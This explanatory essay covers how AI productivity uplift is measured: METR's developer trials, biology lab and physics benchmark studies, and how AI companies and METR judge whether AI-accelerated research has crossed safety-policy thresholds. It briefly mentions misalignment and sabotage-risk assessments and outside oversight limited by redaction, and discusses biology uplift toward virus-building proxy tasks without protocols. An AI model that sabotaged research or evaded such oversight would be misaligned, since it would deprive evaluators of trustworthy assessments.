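The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed these developers very little or quite a lot. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they believed they had made. Taking 20% less time means working 1.25 times as fast, and taking 19% more, as measured, means working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

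Screen recordings suggest why the developers so badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. With AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They probably noticed the time saved more easily than the time added. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI could help them less than it could have helped a newcomer.

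The outside experts, who were economists and machine-learning researchers, predicted less accurately than the developers. They expected far too much of AI, whereas forecasters of benchmark scores have usually expected too little. This is probably because the outside experts were predicting how useful AI would be but had mainly seen evidence of its ability. In early 2025 an AI model could solve about half the problems in SWE-bench Verified and still slow down an expert developer who used it.

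The estimate that people overstate their speed by a factor of 1.5 comes from 16 people using tools that few programmers would choose now, and nobody knows whether it applies to anyone else. If it applied to everyone, it could be used to correct every survey, and the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's employees reported in 2026 would become about 2.7.

### Why METR had to change the experiment

METR began a larger follow-up with newer models later in 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. Both results were too imprecise to rule out that AI had no effect. Even so, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models were making developers materially faster, and that the true gain was probably larger than the data showed.

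Its reason was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her a quarter of her time, but if she enters only the tasks AI doesn't speed up, the measured saving is zero.

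Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which jobs to submit. The trial was supposed to replace developers' beliefs about AI with measurements, but those beliefs still determined what METR could measure.

Developers had also started running several AI agents at once. A job might then take three hours but need only twenty minutes of the developer's attention, while she spent the rest of the time on other jobs. Comparing the time per job with and without AI is therefore no longer a good way to measure her productivity.

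A pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids both problems. All participants used AI for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and counted only their eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

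Nobody has an incentive to withhold work in this design, but it measures only one model's advantage over another. To get the uplift over working without AI, METR would need to multiply 1.8 by the uplift from Opus 4.6, and measuring that would require a group willing to work without AI. The pilot also covers only one task, which a computer can score by timing the script. Participants did not have to choose which script was worth speeding up.

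### METR's November 2026 update

In METR's November 2026 tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks with answers a computer can check, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. Results were weaker on tasks that depend on judgment.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. This failure is informative because METR designs such tests itself, so its staff can recognize a good one. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

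Even so, the models were improving at judgment. A year earlier, METR had rated AI-designed tests "clearly below the bar", but it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the verdict that no design was useful. A design may have met the bar without being worth using, or the two statements may refer to different sets of designs.

Two verbal grades given a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Specialists have to read each answer, and they may disagree about it.

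METR had noticed the same contrast in its tests of individual models. In June 2026, it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had managed before. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information (METR, 2026). By September, METR judged, largely from one contest in training a small language model, that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026).

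People disagree about how much the weakness in judgment matters at work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data to calculate the length of task its models complete 80% of the time. Time horizons derived from benchmark scores were 33 times longer, and the ratio was 41 with similar data from Google.

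A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026. If so, the extrapolators' best defence, that a constant error hardly affects the dates, would not hold for the tasks that matter most.

His comparison also has weaknesses. The longer horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly. Employees also choose which tasks to give a model, and they presumably hand over harder ones as models get better, which would hold down the success rate even as the models improved. To settle the question, someone would have to give old and new models the same sample of company work.

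### Activity, releases and use

Employers usually care more about how much work gets done than about how long each job takes. Two studies from 2026 measured output, on a much larger scale than METR's trials. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they submitted doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

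That is better evidence than a survey, because the company's records show what the developers submitted. But people told to double a number can do it partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces. A steady reversal rate is some reassurance about quality, although it only captures faults that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to undo. If the number of changes doubles and the rate stays the same, the number of reversals also doubles.

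According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Activity rose to as much as 2.8 times its earlier level, and releases rose to 1.3 times theirs. METR's formula for converting coding uplift into research uplift allows a rough estimate of coding's share of the work. If the formula also applies to releases, then 1.3 = 2.8^β, so β is about 0.25. Coding would account for only about a quarter of the work behind a release, and the rest, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, would have sped up very little. Coding's true share could be larger, since 2.8 was the top of the range for activity.

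Some of the extra code may also have gone into bigger releases or software that was still unfinished. Downloads depend on how much software people want, which AI coding tools don't change. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of programming skill, but a reasonable measure of whether the extra programming benefited anyone.

A developer at such a company could honestly report, with records to back it up, that AI had doubled her output, yet her employer might see only a small increase in finished products. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, were wrong about their own working time, and even about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

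### Judging code and judging oneself

The maintainers' verdicts were much more reliable than the developers' reports about themselves. Maintainers judged inconsistently, but they had the code in front of them and didn't know who had written it. METR could also measure their inconsistency by giving them human-written code, and then correct for it. Correcting a developer's self-estimate would require running the experiment it was meant to replace.

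This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable expert intuition. Maintainers who accept bad code hear about it when users complain, but developers get almost no feedback on their estimates of their own performance.

Review by maintainers may not stay this reliable. METR warned that maintainers' standards could shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. A maintainer who uses an AI reviewer to keep up with twice as many submissions is no longer an independent check on AI's work. One who has read mostly AI code for a few years may also come to accept its patterns as normal.

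## Biology and physics: expert estimates against measured results

In biology, AI matched a team of specialists on a test of laboratory knowledge more than five years before most experts expected it to. When researchers then gave the same models to beginners in a real laboratory, they did about as well as beginners who had only the internet. In physics, the leading models scored poorly on standard tests, mostly because of flaws in the tests, while physicists who worked with the models thought they were good.

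### A virology test and the forecasts about it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The Institute asked respondents when AI would reach various levels of ability and how each would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the abstract of the full study, the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The Institute then checked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that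 works on biological threats, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025.

AI reached that level within months of the survey, so the 68 respondents probably misjudged the models of the day as well as the pace of progress. The test was new, so they may have had no past scores to extrapolate from. On the narrow question of when AI would reach that score, a single measurement was much better evidence than their informed opinions.

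The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new AI model, uses a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Virologists wrote and reviewed the multi-select questions, which may have more than one right answer. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8%.

A multi-select format can make a modest difference in knowledge look large. Suppose a question lists five statements and gives credit only for judging all five correctly. A virologist who is right about each statement 74% of the time gets about 22% of such questions right, since 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22. A model that is right 85% of the time gets about 44%.

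### A trial at the laboratory bench

A model that scores well on questions about experiments may not be able to help someone carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this, run by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in biology. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. The models included o3, and their safety filters were off.

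Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt five tasks that together serve as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

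| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen the last row as their main measure in advance. Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone and four did so with AI, so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. With numbers this small, the trial would more likely than not have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners several times more successful, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

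Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. So AI probably helped somewhat, though much less than its test scores might suggest. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

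AI made a much bigger difference when novices worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology questions and exercises, including the virology test. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The 4.16 is not directly comparable to the 1.4, because it measures accuracy on questions rather than success in the laboratory. But a novice can raise her test score by copying the model's answer, whereas in a laboratory she still has to carry it out.

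### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from practice, probably explains only part of the weak result. They reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then work with them at the bench.

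The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people tried a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) finished. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might have done worse even with the right materials. Still, the models had often given wrong advice about a step that required no manual skill.

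A model can outscore virologists on a test and still mislead a beginner, partly because the experts who write test questions include the details that matter, while a beginner may leave out the one on which the answer depends. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. The newer models also no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a new trial might well show more uplift.

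One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), added that such trials may understate what AI makes possible because many people are slow to learn to use it. For instance, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though photographs might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that people rely too much on lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse.

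Trials can't easily keep up with the models. This one took four people more than a year of work, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Forecasts of the trial

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each study group would complete all three core tasks. They collected the forecasts before the results were known. These were the median forecasts.

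| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Experts had underestimated AI's score on the virology test, but they overestimated how much AI would help a beginner. The outside experts who predicted the results of METR's 2025 programming trial also overestimated AI's usefulness.

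Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. Most of the virologists' error came from badly misjudging how many novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

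After seeing the results, 65 of the respondents made new forecasts. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of their forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, five successes is the only result in that range. Such close agreement is hard to justify when a few lucky participants could have changed the outcome of the first trial, especially since the models were improving.

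The survey also casts doubt on the risk estimates in the Institute's earlier study. The median expert in that study gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI had already matched them when Parry and colleagues asked about a very similar risk, yet the median forecast in their survey was again 0.3%. The respondents and the exact questions differed, but experts may be poor at predicting how a test score would change their forecasts.

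### Forty-nine out of fifty in physics

Experts also affect benchmark scores more directly, by supplying the official answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research calculations with answers that nobody could guess or look up. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Many were variations on a recent paper, such as redoing a black-hole calculation in four spacetime dimensions instead of five. With internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33; it solved 46 without access.

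Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the specialists' own. When the specialists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other four systems solved it either. The researchers ran the full test only once for each system, so a repeat might give a slightly different score.

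The result clearly supports the view that AI has reached expert level at well-defined calculations. It is weaker evidence about research, because a physicist had already found each question and turned it into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research. In their experience, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and they tend to suggest new problems about dull details. The team presents these as impressions that other physicists may not share.

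### Wrong answers in the key

AI did much worse on other physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 47.3% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists, and 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. These scores did not match the experience of physicists who used such models in their work, so Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers check the questions in their own subfields.

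The auditors reviewed 98 questions from the Exam that the model had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its official answer, four to the grading and eight to the model.

The corrected score was 78.7%, but this may be too high because the auditors checked only questions the model had failed. They dropped the flawed ones, leaving 116 of 202 questions. If the model had earned nothing on the dropped questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score from 47.3% to about 82%. Any question on which the model had agreed with a wrong official answer stayed in.

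CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, provides better evidence. The auditors checked all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly, repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61% to 87.2%. A repair can make a question easier by stating an assumption that the solver previously had to guess, though Ansari and colleagues say they did not simplify the physics. The official answers to CritPt are secret, so the auditors worked out their own. With the wording unchanged, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they had checked, so most of the gap there came from the answers or the grading.

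Other audits have found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions are incorrect or physically impossible. Ansari and colleagues' rate was much higher, at 43% of the physics set (86 questions), partly because they also counted ambiguous questions as flawed. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which introduces a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the original chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

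These audits support the physicists who trusted their own experience of the models over the published scores. But they don't show that expert judgment was more reliable than the benchmark, since physicists had also written the faulty questions and answers. A benchmark score itself depends on expert judgment, because it measures how often an AI system agrees with the answers experts wrote.

### Why a good key stops being good enough

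A few wrong answers in a key hardly matter while AI is weak. Suppose a fraction k of the official answers are right, a system gives the right answer to a fraction a of the questions, and it never happens to match a wrong official answer. If the errors in the key are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, then

reported score = k × a

and the share of the system's marked errors that fall on questions with a wrong official answer is

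(1 − k) / (1 − ka)

Here are the results for a key that is 95% right.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Marked errors due to a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 72% |

Mistakes in the answer key account for one in ten of the weakest system's marked errors and nearly three-quarters of the strongest system's. Because of these mistakes, a perfect system would score only 95%, which someone watching the trend might take for a limit of AI.

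Chandra and colleagues rechecked the answers on which a strong model disagreed with the key. This method corrects many of these errors, but it can only raise the model's score, because it skips the answers on which the model and the expert agree. The two are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident, but both could have relied on the same mistaken formula in a published paper. It would be fairer to have a second expert solve a random sample of the problems without seeing either answer.

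The virology test may have a similar weakness. Virologists agreed with its official answers on only about a fifth of the questions in their own specialties. Strict scoring could explain much of the disagreement, but some of the official answers may be opinions that other good virologists would dispute. The laboratory trial didn't need an answer key because the judges could measure whether the cells were alive.

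Open research problems have no answer key, and AI has done much worse on them in physics than in mathematics. Ansari and colleagues set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of software that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures. By September 2026 the agents had not fully solved any of them.

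## How AI companies decide that a capability threshold has been crossed

In the summer of 2025, while Active Site's novices were working in the laboratory, OpenAI rated the biological and chemical capability of its new ChatGPT agent "High" and applied the stronger safeguards that go with that rating. The agent could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. Anthropic had done much the same in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

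Respondents to AI Digest's survey put the chance of a High rating in 2025 at 30%. Their Brier score was 0.49, worse than if they had answered 50%. They had to predict how cautious OpenAI would be with ambiguous evidence, under a policy that OpenAI rewrote about three months after the survey closed, so their mistake may have had little to do with biology.

### What the policies count as a crossing

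The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It is High in AI research if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer would. It is Critical in AI research if it can improve AI without people. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI accepts both automated tests and slower studies, such as probing by experts, as evidence. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

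The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that speeds up AI research and another for AI that could replace a team of Google's researchers. A model reaches the first level when its use substantially accelerates AI progress from historical rates, but the framework gives no number for this acceleration. The company relies on early-warning tests, which should alert it before a model reaches the level.

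Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does give a number. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the version in force in November 2026 has two routes to its research threshold. The first is a single model capable of replacing the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive price, which Anthropic thinks is still some way off. The other concerns the company's pace, and has several conditions:

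1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would make in two years at the baseline rate.
2. The pace is compared both with what Anthropic would expect without much AI help and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
4. If the trend continues, it will probably bring still more acceleration.

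To check conditions like these, a company has to compare a series of models, rather than test only one, and then estimate how fast it would have progressed without them.

### From tests to staff surveys

Anthropic used to rely much more on tests of single models. An early version of its policy measured autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025, Anthropic separated the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research from the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI development.

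Tests of this kind are most useful for ruling a skill out, because a model that fails at short research tasks is very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher. Once a model passes them all, the company can't tell from the results whether it could replace one. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level work. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so that safety would not depend on those assessments alone.

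A system card (the safety document published with a model) discussed by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, described every test of AI research skill as close to saturation. The company also had subjective evidence, some of it from its own staff. Heavy users of the model estimated their own uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3, which suggests that a few people reported much larger gains than the rest.

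Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assessed the dangers of its models up to Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey little evidence of the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

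The productivity figures from Anthropic's staff kept rising. The Decoder reported that in March 2026, 130 employees estimated, at the median, that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. In the second quarter, the company's developers produced eight times as much code as they had before coding agents, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

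Records of code don't rely on people rating themselves, but someone still has to estimate how much more research the extra code represents. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that the eightfold increase in code implied a research uplift of more than 2 at Anthropic under every model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagreed. He assumed that a line of code was as good, and as concise, as before. A simple formula raises coding uplift to the power of coding's share of the work, so an eightfold coding uplift gives a research uplift of 2 if coding is one third of a researcher's work, and less than 2 if the share is smaller.

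METR has called surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, partly because they are cheap. When a company is deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, their larger weakness may be that they measure the wrong quantity.

### What has to double

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it defined the research threshold as the point at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean that AI had doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improved, or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

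Under the second meaning, the median of 4 in the March staff survey would have suggested that Anthropic was already far past the threshold. Under the first, a researcher's working four times as fast counts only to the extent that it makes the next model improve faster. That effect may be smaller than fourfold, because an experiment set up in an hour may still wait weeks for computing power.

A staff survey can't establish whether a capability threshold has been crossed, but the slope of a capability index might. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. If models used to gain 15 points a year on it and now gain 30, the pace of progress has doubled.

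METR uses the same idea for quantities that grow exponentially, as Park (2026), in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가*, a detailed Korean summary, explains. The acceleration is then the ratio of the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Suppose, in METR's invented example, that something used to double each year, now grows ninefold, and would have grown threefold without AI. Compared with the past, the acceleration is

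ln 9 / ln 2 ≈ 3.2

but the part due to AI is

ln 9 / ln 3 = 2

Anyone with the data can read the first ratio off a graph, but the second depends on judgment no matter how good the index is, because it includes a growth rate that nobody has observed.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic applied this threshold to the models it had in mid-July. It publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that the speed-up was still below that level. The Risk Report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed an unreleased model that appeared stronger than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted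 that the company was not slowing development broadly.

According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster trends continued.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The private one gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

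METR was right about that. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, so readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic was close to its own threshold.

The two organisations disagreed more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they had not. If the threshold was 2 and the best estimate was 1.97, which way they leaned hardly mattered, because no available measurement could distinguish the two numbers.

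### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with a broader assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR wanted the assessment to describe the acceleration as a whole, not to apply Anthropic's threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests. They did not try the unreleased models.

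Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Much of the public evidence came from the index, whose yearly gain rose from 15 points to 29 after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
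|---|---|
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Taken at face value, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives the true factor a roughly even chance of exceeding 2. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of those alternatives fit the data about equally well. A competent analyst could therefore have used the same scores to report almost no acceleration or a nearly threefold one.

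Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change, which is a particular problem for a threshold that uses the fastest sustained earlier progress as one of its baselines.

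Other evidence suggested that the acceleration was real and lasting. The newest internal models made it much harder to believe that there had been a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. One could argue for that view from public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it, so released and unreleased models could go on the same graph.

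An outsider extrapolating from public scores in autumn 2026 therefore lacked the most informative data points, so mostly Anthropic got the advance warning that extrapolation is supposed to provide.

The acceleration also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Both expectations were too low, as most forecasts of benchmark scores have been.

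### How much was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. The guess applies only to that month because METR thought factors other than AI had probably been important in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

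Applying the 80% to the index gives a different answer from the headline. The yearly gain rose by 14 points, from 15 to 29. If AI accounted for 80% of that rise, Anthropic would have gained about 17.8 points a year without it, so AI would have multiplied the yearly gain by 29/17.8, or about 1.6. Lifland and colleagues got 1.7 from METR's rounder figures.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on the baseline. By METR's central estimates, its progress was about double the historical rate, but less than double what it would have been without AI. The policy mentions both comparisons. If the threshold requires double both rates, the estimates fall short of it. If it requires only that the pace has doubled since before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, the estimates are right at the threshold.

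*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) took the second reading and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Her conclusion is reasonable on that reading, but the error bars are too wide for it to be much more than probable.

### Reconciling a factor of 12 with a factor of 2

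In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Programmers had judged their own speed badly in METR's 2025 trial, which is a reason to doubt the polls, but Cotra argues that 12 is roughly what one should expect if progress has doubled.

Cotra argues that AI capabilities improve through both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so if only the algorithms improve faster, their pace has to more than double for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they need to improve three times as fast, and if they account for two thirds, two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

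Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace at which algorithms improve grows with the square root of labour, so

labour uplift = (speed-up in algorithms)²

which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress use up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help researchers more to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, but says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

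This argument shows that the employees' answer and METR's answer are compatible, because one concerns people and the other concerns models. But it only weakly supports either answer, because it could also have explained an answer of 6 or 20 from the employees. Small changes in the assumptions also make a large difference. For instance, if labour mattered more than computing power, a smaller uplift would be enough to double progress.

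METR's weighting seems right. It gave the index a large role because the index's calculation is explicit, used interviews to look for causes, and relied on its own judgment where those two left a gap. The polls contributed very little. But the weighting also depended on evidence that the public can't see.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state whether its conclusions depended on the removed material.

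METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October and published a shorter version two weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny, the published version lacks important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its high-level conclusions and describe the redacted material in general terms, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

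The redactions hide more about some of the threshold's conditions than others. Outsiders know the approximate slope of the index, but much less about why METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and little about whether the trend is likely to continue, which is the policy's last condition. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

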